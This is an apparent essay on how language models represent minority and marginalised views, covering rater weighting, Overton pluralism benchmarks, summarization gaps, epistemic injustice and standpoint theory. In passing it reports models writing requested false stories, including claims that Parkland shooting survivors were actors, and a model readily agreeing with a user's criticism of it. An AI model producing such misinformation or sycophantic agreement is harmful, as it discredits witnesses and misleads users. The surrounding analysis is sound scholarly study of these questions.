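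Some gaps did not favour the dominant group. Women scored slightly higher than men on average, and people on farms or in the countryside matched the models better than people in big cities. Wightman and colleagues suggest that traditional views may account for the lower scores of religious people, since some questions concerned gender equality and gay rights. Their study does not show which effect produced the gaps. The rich are not a majority in Europe, so neither proportional reproduction nor amplification of the European public's views would favour them. Skewed recruitment, the writing that models learn from, or the values that companies deliberately train for might favour them.

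Other recent work finds that models' answers are too uniform. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) finds that when a model is asked to answer as a "typical person", its answers vary much less than people's do and fall among those of Catholic European countries. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave GPT-6-sol a range of invented American identities and found that on three of five survey questions, the model chose the same side for 97% to 100% of them. Amplification would produce answers like these, but neither paper traces the uniformity to a majority among the raters.

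Models also don't always favour one group. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) had models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, answer as members of several hundred demographic groups. The typical result was fairly close to each group's real answers, scoring 0.83 out of 1, but it scored only 0.06 on whether the right groups differed from one another. Some models exaggerated the differences between groups and assigned them to the wrong people. Errors like these can leave a group less well represented without giving another group more influence.

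Small groups also face a problem largely unrelated to how a developer weights them. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tested 17 models on the preferences of 6,919 Reddit communities and found that accuracy fell for communities with few subscribers. The models may have read too little text by these communities' members, and giving the groups equal weight in training would not supply the missing text.

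### The case for counting each person equally

A majoritarian can reply that fairness requires equal weight per person. If 80% of people prefer an answer and a model gives it 80% of the time, nobody counts for more than anybody else. Any other weighting would give some people extra influence because of the group they belong to.

This is a good defence of proportional reproduction, but only if the raters are a fair sample of the population. Skewed recruitment makes some people count for more than others, so a consistent majoritarian should object to it as firmly as the critics do.

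Giving raters equal weight also seems to rule out amplifying the majority's share, since if 20 of 100 raters get their preferred answer only once in a million responses, they have lost almost their entire share. But a majoritarian could defend amplification by comparing it to an election, in which a candidate with 80% of the vote wins the whole office and few people think the loser should govern for a fifth of the term.

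There is also a practical argument for always giving the majority's answer, since this can satisfy more users. Suppose that users divide in the same way as the raters and that each is satisfied only by the answer they prefer. A model that always gives A satisfies 80% of them. A model that gives A 80% of the time satisfies 68%, because it disappoints a fifth of the majority while pleasing a fifth of the minority. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect with film recommendations. People preferred the choices of standard RLHF to random ones 78% of the time, against 60% for the most proportional version. They also prove that no method can both satisfy their proportionality axiom and always choose an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote.

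The comparison with elections works best where one decision has to apply to everyone, such as whether a model should ever give instructions for making a weapon. Unlike an elected office, which can have only one holder, a chatbot can give different answers to different people. On religious dress, it could present both positions or argue from whichever perspective the user requests. In principle this could satisfy nearly all users, so the 80% that looked like a success is a poor result by comparison.

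Elections also give the losers some hope of winning next time. If the same twenty people are outnumbered on a hundred questions, strong optimization gives them none of the answers they prefer, while proportional matching would give them about a fifth. This is a serious objection to amplification, though proportional matching would protect an outnumbered group of rich people just as well.

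## Who decides which views count as reasonable

Overton pluralism seems to avoid the problems of weighting views by each group's share, because a model that presents every reasonable view includes the position with 15% support alongside the one with 55%. Critics reply that power has already influenced which views count as reasonable. Ratto and colleagues ask what counts as reasonable, "and for whom?"

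The argument runs as follows:

1. A view enters the range when enough people, or enough experts, support it.
2. A view gains support only if some people voice it and others hear it.
3. People have unequal chances of being heard, and those with more discursive power have better ones.
4. The range of reasonable views therefore inherits this inequality.

If this is right, better surveys won't solve the problem, since a perfect survey would only record the results of unequal hearing more accurately.

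### Do the premises hold?

The premise that an answer needs popular support to count as reasonable is only partly true. Under the definition by Sorensen and colleagues, suggestive evidence can also make an answer reasonable, even if hardly anyone believes it. This helps unpopular answers more on factual questions, such as whether a new drug works, than on moral ones, where people disagree about what would count as evidence. In both cases, someone has to care enough to collect the evidence.

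The premise about voice draws on an older dispute in political science. In the 1950s and 1960s, American scholars known as pluralists measured power by who got their way in open conflicts, and found that different groups won on different issues. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that powerful people also control which issues come up for decision, for example by refusing to hear a group's grievances. The political theorist Steven Lukes went further, and a blog post, *Lukes on power* (2010), quotes his view that the most effective use of power is to stop conflict "from arising in the first place". People who lose out may then "not express or even be conscious of their interests". A wife who grew up believing that marriage includes a duty to have sex may blame herself for not wanting it, and so would report no complaint in a survey.

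Taken literally, the premise is too strong. People can hold a view they have never heard anyone express, and an anonymous survey can find it. Lukes describes a deeper case, in which people have not formed the view at all, so somebody else has to say what they would think under fairer conditions. Lukes insisted that such claims rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. A researcher could check, for instance, whether wives start to object once they have their own income and can safely leave. Without such a test, any movement could claim the silent agreement of people who reject it.

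There is more agreement that people have unequal chances of being heard. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described how private citizens in eighteenth-century Europe met in coffee houses and salons to debate public affairs as though they were equals. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, replied that ignoring differences of status in a discussion usually helps those with higher status. Fraser also argued that women, workers and others excluded from the official public formed their own publics, which she called subaltern counterpublics. The American feminist movement, for example, used its own journals, bookshops, conferences and research centres to turn domestic violence from a private matter into a public issue.

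Fraser's history supports the premise but weakens the conclusion. Excluded groups spoke up and eventually changed what other people considered reasonable, so the range of reasonable views seems to exclude such groups temporarily rather than permanently. But the exclusion can last for generations, and a developer has to fix the range at some date.

### Rape in marriage as a test case

Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, wrote that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife because, by marrying him, she had given consent she could not take back. Nineteenth-century women's rights campaigners attacked husbands' power to force sex on their wives, as did John Stuart Mill in 1869, but their objection had little place in respectable discussion. Fraser includes "marital rape" among the terms that feminists invented in the late twentieth century, and before that many women had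 no settled name for what had happened to them. England's highest court abandoned Hale's rule only in 1991.

Imagine a developer in 1965 who wants a model to present every reasonable answer to the question of whether a husband can rape his wife. Suppose that 8% of women and no men would say yes, which makes 4% of adults. (These figures are invented.)

A support threshold of 5% excludes the claim that a husband who forces his wife to have sex commits rape, while a threshold of 3% includes it. The wording of the question matters as much as the threshold. Many more people might have agreed that such a husband does something wrong than that he commits rape, so whoever writes the question has a large influence on the result.

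A panel of legal experts would probably have excluded the claim too. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors, published a model criminal code under which a man could not be guilty of raping his wife. In 1984 most members of an official committee on criminal law in England still wanted to keep the exemption for couples living together. People who ran refuges for battered wives might have advised differently, but in 1965 there were hardly any refuges. Evidence also came late. In 1978 the sociologist Diana Russell surveyed women in San Francisco, and about one in seven of those who had ever married described a rape or attempted rape by a husband.

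### How researchers measure coverage

Survey clustering instead starts from what respondents write and how they react to one another. The best-known example is OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the census on age, sex, ethnicity and political party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions, so each question had about 60 respondents. Fifteen of the questions were on politics and 45 were on subjects such as family, work and religion.

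Participants wrote a short statement of their own view, then rated the answers of eight models from 1 to 5 on how well each one represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other people. An algorithm grouped participants who voted alike into clusters, and the researchers treated each cluster as a viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if the cluster's members give its answer an average rating of at least 4. Then

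coverage = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints found

and a model's score is its average coverage over all the questions.

The main score counts every cluster equally, while a second version weights clusters by size. Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about carbon emissions that produced clusters of 49, 3 and 8 people. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied only the 49, who wanted strict rules, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick satisfied only the 3, who wanted rules balanced against economic costs. Both models score 0.33 when clusters count equally. When clusters are weighted by size, o4-mini scores 0.82 and Llama 4 Maverick scores 0.05.

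Adjusted for question difficulty, the equal-count scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to just under 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Even choosing the best of the eight answers for each viewpoint would have scored only 0.69. The models thus left out most of the views the researchers found, but they didn't simply side with the majority. People in larger clusters felt only slightly better represented (a correlation of 0.25). On the weighted version, seven of the eight models scored lower than a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest cluster on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large clusters may vary more, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

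This method would probably have treated the 1965 claim more favourably than a threshold or a panel would. With 4% support, there is about a 91% chance that at least one of 60 respondents holds the view. Very small clusters can also count. The published scores for a question about diversity programmes imply that one of the four clusters contained a single person.

But someone would first have had to put the question in the survey. For the political part, the researchers began with 30 questions that an earlier study had chosen as politically important, and tested them on 100 people, with about ten answering each question. They dropped questions on which nearly everyone agreed, or which participants rated as very unimportant. If 4% of people hold a view, the chance that none of ten respondents holds it is about two in three, so the question about husbands would probably have been dropped as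 settled. The filter was sensible, since the researchers wanted questions that divide people, but it still works as agenda control in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, because a grievance that hardly anyone recognizes yet produces the same survey results as a consensus.

Coverage of views should also be measured separately from coverage of topics. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared generated book reviews with people's reviews. Gemini 2.5, asked to write as various personas, touched on 98% of the topics that people raised, but all the models covered whole perspectives much worse than topics. A model could likewise mention headscarves in every answer about religious dress without giving a wearer's reasons.

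Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to report coverage together with validity, the proportion of the views a model lists that match one people support. Otherwise a model could score well by listing every view it can generate. But validity also penalizes a model for raising a view missing from the reference set. If the 1965 survey had found three views, and a model gave those three and added that husbands can commit rape, its coverage would be perfect but its validity would fall to 75%. Wu and Bodhwani acknowledge that the people who propose and judge the views determine what the measure rewards.

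### Newer scores and training for coverage

Poole-Dayan and colleagues later had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would rate newer models on the 15 political questions. The older o4-mini still scored highest at 0.362, ahead of Grok-4 (0.348), GPT-5.1 (0.327) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.188), which suggests that newer models don't necessarily cover more views.

Developers can also train models directly to cover a range of views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models using a list of reference perspectives for each situation. The reward depended mainly on the proportion of the list that an answer matched, and each perspective in the answer could match only one item. A smaller reward for distinctness discouraged repetition. Without it, the model they tested wrote longer and longer answers to match more items.

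Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.337 on OvertonBench when instructed to give several perspectives. Training raised its score to 0.428 without that instruction. GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 with the instruction. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the responses, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the human ratings. On Fu and colleagues' own test, the trained model beat GPT-5.4 by 47 to 39. The difference between the tests probably matters, because their test uses the same kind of perspectives as the training.

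An AI model generated the perspectives in Fu and colleagues' data, and people only reviewed them afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that the data may be biased towards the values of majority groups. Reviewers can reject a bad suggestion more easily than they can notice a missing one, so a model trained this way may learn to reproduce the earlier model's range of perspectives, including its gaps.

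### What happens to unusual opinions in a summary

Summaries can also leave out views that people have already expressed. Governments and citizens' assemblies have begun to use language models to condense thousands of comments into a few pages. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models do this. To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 2,000 opinions from people in the United States, half on tariffs and half on how AI has changed people's lives. They asked each person whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. A separate model, trained on human ratings, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

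Every summarizing model represented self-described minority opinions less well than other opinions. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software that finds texts with few close neighbours to identify statistically unusual opinions. For these, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen sets of opinions differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the gaps. The gaps are modest but not trivial, given that the best and worst of the 18 models differed by about 0.07 in overall quality.

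Everyone in this study had the same chance to write a comment, so the summarizing alone caused some views to be heard less than others. This supports the critics' second and third premises. But the study measured how rare opinions were, not how much power the people holding them had. Fewer than 10% of the opinions in the two minority sets appeared in both. Some participants who described themselves as a minority were merely unsure about tariffs, and one who was statistically unusual used AI to help ferment kombucha. The scoring model's ratings also correlated only moderately with those of human judges, at about 0.48. Testing whether summaries lose more of what marginalized groups write would require knowing who wrote each comment.

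### Hateful views and silenced ones

Any range of reasonable views must exclude something, and lowering the bar for silenced views also lowers it for hateful ones. In the invented survey, 4% of adults thought that a husband who forced his wife to have sex was committing rape. Perhaps 4% of adults today would take the vote away from a religious minority. A support threshold treats these two views the same way, and so does a rule that counts every cluster equally. This is a good objection to critics who only want a wider range.

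Fraser denied that counterpublics, which excluded groups form, are "always necessarily virtuous", as an essay in La Vie des idées (2015) notes. Movements that want to exclude other people also have their own newspapers and meeting places, and often complain that nobody listens to them.

It may help to ask how a view came to have so little support. Governments, universities and newspapers supported theories of racial superiority for a long time before most people rejected them, whereas the claim about marital rape had barely been discussed publicly. Low support is stronger evidence against a view when it follows a long public argument. People will disagree about the history, but a developer can at least investigate it without first deciding which view is correct.

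This test doesn't cover new hateful ideas, so a developer has to judge their content, for example by asking whether they would deny other people basic rights. Such judgments can go wrong in the way the critics fear, since many people in 1965 would have called the claim about marital rape an attack on the family. But that example is convenient for the critics because the claim eventually became widely accepted, and many other views with 4% support deserve no more than that.

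A system can describe a view without counting it as reasonable. Ratto and colleagues suggest that a system can treat oppressive perspectives as risks or objections instead of giving them equal standing in the discussion. For example, a model could tell a user that hostility to Muslims motivates some support for bans on religious dress, without presenting that hostility as a reasonable position.

### Equal counting, labels and separate ranges

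Counting each group equally, as OvertonBench does, stops a large group from dominating the score. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies the same measure to factions of lawmakers. In its example, 13 lawmakers form four factions of five, four, two and two members. A statement that satisfies only the two largest factions scores 0.5, although they include 9 of the 13. This gives whoever writes the statement a reason to consider the small factions. The measure does not help views that never formed a cluster, and the paper notes that longer texts could score higher just by addressing more factions.

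The result also depends on how views are divided. Wu and Bodhwani point out that under equal weighting, splitting a perspective in two can increase its influence even if nobody changes their mind. If supporters of a ban on religious dress divide into those who care most about teachers and those who care most about police officers, they go from holding one of three views to holding two of four. OvertonBench's algorithm found 3 clusters on transgender rights and 19 on the firing of government workers, though it seems unlikely that Americans have six times as many opinions about the firings.

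Sorensen and colleagues proposed labelling each view with its support, which would let a model include rare views without implying that they are common. In 1965 the label would have shown that 4% of adults agreed. Readers could easily take that accurate figure as a reason to ignore the claim, and the figure would itself reflect who had been heard. A better label would have added that everyone who agreed was a woman, which might have led readers to wonder why. But most questions have no suitable survey, so a model might invent the figures.

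The most direct reply to the argument is to use a separate range of views for each group, which changes whose support a view needs. Wu and Bodhwani describe a version of Overton pluralism in which the reference set of views varies by group. With a 5% threshold, the claim about marital rape is excluded when the group is all adults but included when it is women, 8% of whom hold it.

The developer would still have to decide what each user sees. If men saw only the men's range, the people who most needed to hear the claim would never come across it. It would be better to show everyone any view that passes in at least one group, but then a small extremist movement that got onto the list of groups could put its views in front of everybody.

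Sample size is a more ordinary obstacle. Muslims are about 1% of the US population, so a representative group of 60 respondents will often include none. Getting 30 Muslim respondents for each question would take a representative sample of about 3,000 people. Recruiting extra people from small groups would be cheaper. With 30 respondents from a group, there is about a 90% chance that at least one holds a view shared by 8% of that group.

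## Unfair credibility and missing concepts in what models say

A model can include a view in its answer and still treat it poorly. It might present the view as a feeling while stating the opposing view as a fact, or describe a group's experience in words that its members would never use. Counting the views in an answer would not reveal this, although asking people whether the answer represents them, as OvertonBench does, might catch some of it. Critics who study such differences mostly use terms from the British philosopher Miranda Fricker, who argued in 2007 that people can be wronged in a distinctive way as knowers. She called this epistemic injustice and described two forms of it.

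### Disbelief and missing words

Testimonial injustice happens when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* retells Fricker's example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects that Tom Ripley is behind her fiancé's disappearance because Ripley has rings that her fiancé had promised never to take off. The fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition, although she has good evidence and is right. Fricker does not count an honest misjudgment made without prejudice as an injustice.

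Some people say less because they expect not to be believed, which philosophers call testimonial smothering. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* (2020) gives the example of a woman on a company board who limits what she says because she knows her colleagues will not take it seriously. This matters for language models because they cannot learn from testimony that nobody wrote down.

Hermeneutical injustice happens when people cannot make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concept they need. The concept must be missing partly because their group has had little say in forming shared concepts. Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who worked in a nuclear physics department at Cornell University in the early 1970s and quit after a professor made repeated sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no name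 for what had happened and gave "personal reasons", so officials refused her claim. The professor also lacked the concept, but he did not need it. Women who met to compare similar experiences later settled on the term "sexual harassment".

In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) build on Fricker's account but acknowledge the criticism that it gives too little credit to Black feminist scholars who explored similar ideas earlier. The criticism also applies to the example of sexual harassment, since several of the women who brought the first American lawsuits over it were Black.

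Credibility excess, a related idea that is especially useful for AI, means believing someone more than they deserve. Fricker thought this was usually an advantage to the person believed, and she focused her theory on deficits. But when two accounts conflict, trusting one too much often means trusting the other too little. The father in the screenplay makes both mistakes, since he also trusts Ripley too much.

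Wilful hermeneutical ignorance is the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus's term for when marginalized people already have a good concept for their experience but members of the dominant group refuse to learn it. Refusing to learn a concept is different from understanding it and disagreeing. A judge in the 1980s who had read feminist arguments about rape in marriage and rejected them may have been wrong without being ignorant in this sense.

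### An imagined answer, marked up

Suppose that a user asks whether employers may ban religious dress, and a model gives this answer (the letters are for reference):

> (a) Rules against religious symbols keep public institutions neutral. (b) Some Muslim women feel that these rules limit their careers. (c) The question is how far employers should go to accommodate visible signs of faith. (d) For many women, the headscarf is a way of expressing their cultural identity.

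The answer is polite and mentions both sides, so it would do well on a simple count of views.

Sentence (a) presents a contested claim as fact. This wording gives supporters of bans more credibility than their argument warrants. Opponents of bans would reply that a rule keeping some believers out of classrooms is not neutral.

Sentence (b) has the opposite fault, because "some feel" is too weak for a claim anyone can check. In 2021 a school in Chelsea, Quebec, moved the teacher Fatemeh Anvari out of her classroom because wearing a hijab at work broke Bill 21. People can dispute whether the law is justified, but it has affected at least one person's work.

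Sentence (c) frames the question from the employer's side. "Accommodate" implies that a bare head is normal and a headscarf is an exception that needs permission. A wearer might instead ask when an employer may turn someone away for following her religion. She might also speak of "gendered Islamophobia", scholars' term for hostility aimed at Muslim women in particular. If models almost never used such terms even where relevant, critics could reasonably compare this to wilful ignorance. But using the term also means taking a side, so a model should attribute it to the people who use it.

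Sentence (d) describes one group's experience in another group's vocabulary. For wearers who see the headscarf as a religious duty, "expressing cultural identity" makes it sound more like a personal style. Dominik (2025) calls this kind of error misinterpretation, in which the dominant group has a concept that seems to fit but gives it different content, and so attributes to speakers meanings they did not intend. The change also weakens the wearers' argument, because an employer can more easily ask someone to express her identity after work than to suspend a religious duty during working hours.

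Sentence (a) needs an attribution, such as "supporters argue", but sentence (b) needs less hedging, so hedging every sentence would not fix the answer. One answer also proves little about a model, because the model might reverse the pattern the next time someone asks. The critics' case depends on the model repeatedly using weaker wording for the same groups.

### Two accounts of epistemic injustice in AI

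Kay and colleagues distinguish four ways in which generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other media, can contribute to epistemic injustice:

- amplified testimonial injustice, in which a model repeats prejudices from its training data
- manipulative testimonial injustice, in which people use a model to fabricate material that discredits a group
- hermeneutical ignorance, in which a model misrepresents people's experience because it lacks the cultural context
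- access injustice, in which some groups get worse information than others

For the first, Kay and colleagues rely on tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In January 2023 NewsGuard asked GPT-3.5 to write 100 false stories, and it wrote 80. In March GPT-4 wrote all 100. One story claimed that bereaved parents and survivors of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were actors, which directly attacks the credibility of witnesses. But the tests measured whether two now-obsolete models would write falsehoods on request. They don't show whose accounts a model treats as credible when a user asks an ordinary question. Kay and colleagues concede that the tests simulated misinformation and were not an authentic case of injustice.

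Their example of hermeneutical ignorance is a set of pictures by Midjourney, an image generator, of imaginary group selfies from the past. Spanish conquistadors and Aztec warriors beam at the camera together. The pictures give everyone a modern American smile and leave out the violence of the conquest.

*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) sorts the growing list of injustices into seven general classes. Besides Fricker's two, they include shutting people out of a shared inquiry, controlling what evidence they can see, and devaluing their intellectual work, as when companies outsource data labelling to poorer countries and rarely credit it. Mollema places Kay and colleagues' four kinds under Fricker's two and adds "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which AI systems gradually displace a community's own ways of making sense of life.

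The main example comes from the Akan people of West Africa, whose word for what gives life to the body is *okra*. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT "What gives life to the body?" and three similar questions, and none of the answers used Akan concepts. Mollema accepts that a model can define *okra* when asked, and does not think it should answer in Akan terms by default, but objects that such concepts never appear unless the user already knows them.

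This looks more like the neglect of available concepts that Pohlhaus described than hermeneutical injustice in Fricker's sense, because the concept exists and the model can explain it. Unlike the neglect Pohlhaus described, though, it can happen without anyone deciding on it. Whether a model should mention *okra* also depends on the reference population. Akan people are nearly half of Ghana's population, so if enough of them would explain life in these terms, an Overton-pluralistic model for Ghana should mention it, while a model for Canada probably need not.

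Four questions to one chatbot can show that a concept is missing from its usual answers, but showing erasure would require evidence that Akan people who use chatbots come to rely less on their own concepts. It is also hard to tell what a better system would do. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), which compares how researchers define such harms, finds Mollema's alternative unclear and offers only a guess that it would support a wider range of ways of knowing.

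### Why a model's wording carries weight

A chatbot's choice between "is" and "some feel" would do little harm if readers considered the chatbot unreliable. Kay and colleagues therefore argue that testimonial injustice by an algorithm requires credibility excess, meaning that people must believe the system over the person it discredits.

*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about this excess trust. "Positionality" is a term from feminist scholarship for the social position from which someone speaks, which a speaker can state openly and others can challenge. Feminist theorists used it to explain why people trust marginalized speakers too little, and Murray-Rust and colleagues use it to ask why people trust language models too much. They suggest four causes: people tend to think of machines as objective, conversation makes a model's output seem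 like someone's considered speech, large companies back the models, and the technology is associated with whiteness. They don't measure how large the excess is or how much each cause contributes.

Murray-Rust and colleagues also object to the word "bias", because a bias is a deviation from some standard and most open-ended questions have no agreed standard. If someone asks whether sentence (a) is biased, others can reply that it is less biased than some other sentence. Murray-Rust and colleagues instead ask where the sentence comes from, which leads them to particular decisions. They trace these through the texts people wrote, the selection of texts for training, the work of raters, the developer's hidden instructions, the application and the conversation. At each stage they distinguish who the makers were, what the makers intended and what the system does. For example, the makers of C4,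 a large collection of web pages for training models, tried to filter out harmful text, but their filter also removed African American English and writing about LGBTQ people.

The conversation may affect a model's answer more than one would expect. In an audit they cite, the framing around a question explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. The word "accommodate" in the imagined answer might therefore have come from the user.

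Murray-Rust and colleagues ask whether it is right to take a concept that marginalized people developed for their own use and apply it to corporate products. They reply that they use it to criticize the authority of those products. This doesn't fully resolve the worry, because a company could adopt the vocabulary and describe its model's slant as one more perspective that deserves respect, when the slant results from choices the company could change.

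### How to tell prejudice from a difference in evidence

A direct test would keep the claim and the evidence the same and change only the speaker. A researcher could give a model two reports that a factory machine is unsafe, identical except that one comes from a cleaner and the other from a manager, and ask for a summary. The researcher would then count how often the model writes "the machine is unsafe" and how often it writes "she claims that the machine is unsafe" for each speaker. A consistent difference between the two speakers, across enough claims and with the identities swapped, would be good evidence of a credibility deficit.

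Anecdotes are much weaker evidence. *Co-Construction Blindness and Asymmetric Epistemic Vulnerability in Human-LLM Interaction* (Ximenes, 2026) reports a conversation about the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had publicly concluded that a chatbot was conscious. When Ximenes told a model that it had been defensive of Dawkins, it agreed and attributed this to the respect for him in its training data. That may be true, but models often agree with a user's criticism, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour does not measure that behaviour.

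Kay and colleagues describe a study that comes closer to a test. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular Israeli airstrikes. The model gave higher numbers in Arabic than in Hebrew, and in one case it was more likely to deny in Hebrew that the strike had happened. The events were the same in both languages, so they cannot explain the gap, but differences in what people had written about them in each language could. The study also varied the language of the question rather than the identity of a witness.

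Outside such tests, the evidence for two claims usually differs. A model may hedge the cleaner's report but not the manager's because the manager's comes with an inspection certificate. That justification is weaker if evidence is missing because people were disbelieved earlier. After Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to a polluted river in 2014, residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage. Officials repeatedly dismissed them until academic researchers found dangerous levels of lead. A model summarizing the dispute before those tests would have found official assurances on one side and residents' complaints on the other, and might have written that the water was safe although some residents were worried. That summary would have matched the documents, but the residents' reports were evidence too, and they lacked laboratory results partly because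 the people with laboratories had not listened. A fairer summary would have presented what residents saw and smelled as observations, and added that nobody independent had yet tested the water.

Missing data can also be mistaken for a missing concept. In *Equity Bias*, Lockwood (2026) gives an example of hermeneutical injustice in which diagnostic tools missed liver disease in women twice as often as in men, because most of the training cases were male. But doctors already have the concept of liver disease and apply it to women. The tools needed more women's records, but more data about resignations for "personal reasons" would not have given Carmita Wood the word she needed.

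### Can a system without beliefs wrong a speaker?

In Fricker's account, hearers are people with prejudices, and it is doubtful whether a language model has prejudices. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) treats AI systems as having beliefs that can be unjust. Dogkas, in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, argues that language models hold no moral beliefs and only express a statistical average of human norms.

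Parts of Fricker's theory don't depend on this dispute. In her view, a stereotype can distort someone's judgment even if the person doesn't believe it, as when a committed feminist still finds female candidates less convincing. A model's learned associations could work similarly. Her full definition of a prejudicial stereotype is harder to apply to a model, because it involves resisting contrary evidence out of ethically bad feeling. Hermeneutical injustice is easier to apply, since it comes from gaps in a society's shared concepts and doesn't require a prejudiced individual.

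It seems simplest to locate the wrong in what people do with the system. A newspaper has no beliefs either, but if it regularly prints men's accounts as fact and women's as allegations, the women are wronged and its editors are responsible. Developers are in a similar position, except that they don't read each answer before it appears.

Another of Fricker's examples suggests when developers become blameworthy. Solomon grows up in a small rural community where everyone thinks that women are bad at abstract reasoning, and he meets no evidence against it. Fricker blames him only once he has studied alongside very capable women at university and kept his opinion. A developer who has never had reason to suspect a pattern like the one in the imagined answer resembles the young Solomon, though a large company has far less excuse than he did for not looking. A developer who changes nothing after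 a careful audit has shown the pattern resembles Solomon at university.

### Models as a source of missing concepts

Models can also help people who lack a word for their experience. Kay and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could offer alternative interpretations, find historical accounts, or pass on similar experiences that other users have agreed to share. Suppose a woman writes that her husband checks her phone, keeps her bank card and decides which friends she may see. A model can tell her that many people call this coercive control and that it has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015. She doesn't need to know the term first, as she would with a dictionary and often with a search engine.

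This is a real benefit, and it complicates the critics' argument, because the model draws on the same writing that they blame for repeating dominant views. But the model mostly spreads concepts that someone has already worked out. Carmita Wood could have learned from a model trained only on texts from before 1975 that other women had left jobs for similar reasons, if any had written about it. The model might even have suggested a name for the experience. The women who met to compare their experiences also gained allies and a campaign, and Kay and colleagues accept that chatbots are no substitute for such organizing.

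Credibility excess may also lead a user to accept a concept that doesn't fit. If a woman mentions that her parents are pleased she wears a headscarf, and a model replies that this sounds like coercive control, she may start to doubt a decision that was her own. The reply, though meant to help, would have recast her experience in someone else's terms. The model would do better to offer the term as one possibility, explain what it usually covers, and ask whether it matches what happened.

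## Standpoint theory and the evidence from rating studies

Fricker wrote about people who get less credibility than they deserve. Standpoint theory makes the bolder claim that people in marginalized positions can understand some things better than others do. If that is true, a developer who averages everyone's ratings may get a less accurate result as well as a less fair one, because the average can give too little weight to the judgments most likely to be right.

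### Three claims about position and knowledge

Feminist thinkers developed standpoint theory in the 1970s and 1980s from the Marxist idea that workers can see how capitalism operates in ways that owners cannot. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock argued in 1983 that women's work of raising children and running households could likewise reveal how male power works. The philosopher Sandra Harding urged scientists to begin their research from the lives of marginalized people. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about the "outsider within", such as a Black domestic worker who sees a white family up close without belonging to it.

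Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, separate three claims that standpoint theorists generally share.

The situated knowledge thesis holds that what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation. For example, a woman who wears a headscarf learns how an interviewer's manner can change when she walks in, and the interviewer may never notice. The phrase comes from a 1988 essay by Donna Haraway, who rejected the pretence that anyone can see everything from no particular position. Haraway also denied that all perspectives are equally good, and warned against romanticizing the view of the less powerful.

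The achievement thesis holds that people reach a standpoint together, by reflecting on oppression and resisting it, and that belonging to an oppressed group is not enough. Carmita Wood, for example, experienced sexual harassment before anyone had worked out the concept. According to Fazelpour and Fleisher, outsiders can also reach a standpoint, but only if they take part in that shared inquiry with members of the group.

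The epistemic advantage thesis holds that people who have reached a standpoint often have better access to knowledge about certain subjects. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of a Black woman in the United States who recognizes that "Strong Black Woman", though used as praise, can be a harmful stereotype. The philosopher Alison Wylie, who restated the theory in 2003, stressed that no group has this advantage automatically and that whether someone has it depends on the question. For example, the headscarf wearer may know a lot about job interviews but nothing special about constitutional law.

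Someone can accept the first claim and reject the third, since everyone could see a part without anyone seeing more than the others.

Fazelpour and Fleisher apply the theory to hate speech. If a few raters recognize a veiled insult and the rest don't, a majority vote discards the best-informed judgments. Recruiting more raters from the insulted group won't necessarily help, because the new raters may never have had the chance to develop the relevant standpoint. It may also lead the developer to believe wrongly that the problem is solved. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders and advocacy groups, which raises the question of who may speak for a group. They also want raters to give reasons and see one another's, because a lone dissenting label could come from a careless rater or from the only one who noticed a veiled insult.

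### If every view is partial, why trust one more?

*The Bias Paradox in Feminist Standpoint Epistemology* explains why two of Harding's claims are hard to reconcile. She claimed that all scientific knowledge is socially situated, and that unprivileged positions tend to produce "less partial and less distorted" views. But calling one view less distorted seems to require an impartial standard, and the first claim casts doubt on whether anyone has one. The philosopher Louise Antony named this problem the bias paradox in 1993. According to *The bias paradox*, it seems to force a choice between accepting impartial objectivity and losing any principled way to say that women's oppression is real.

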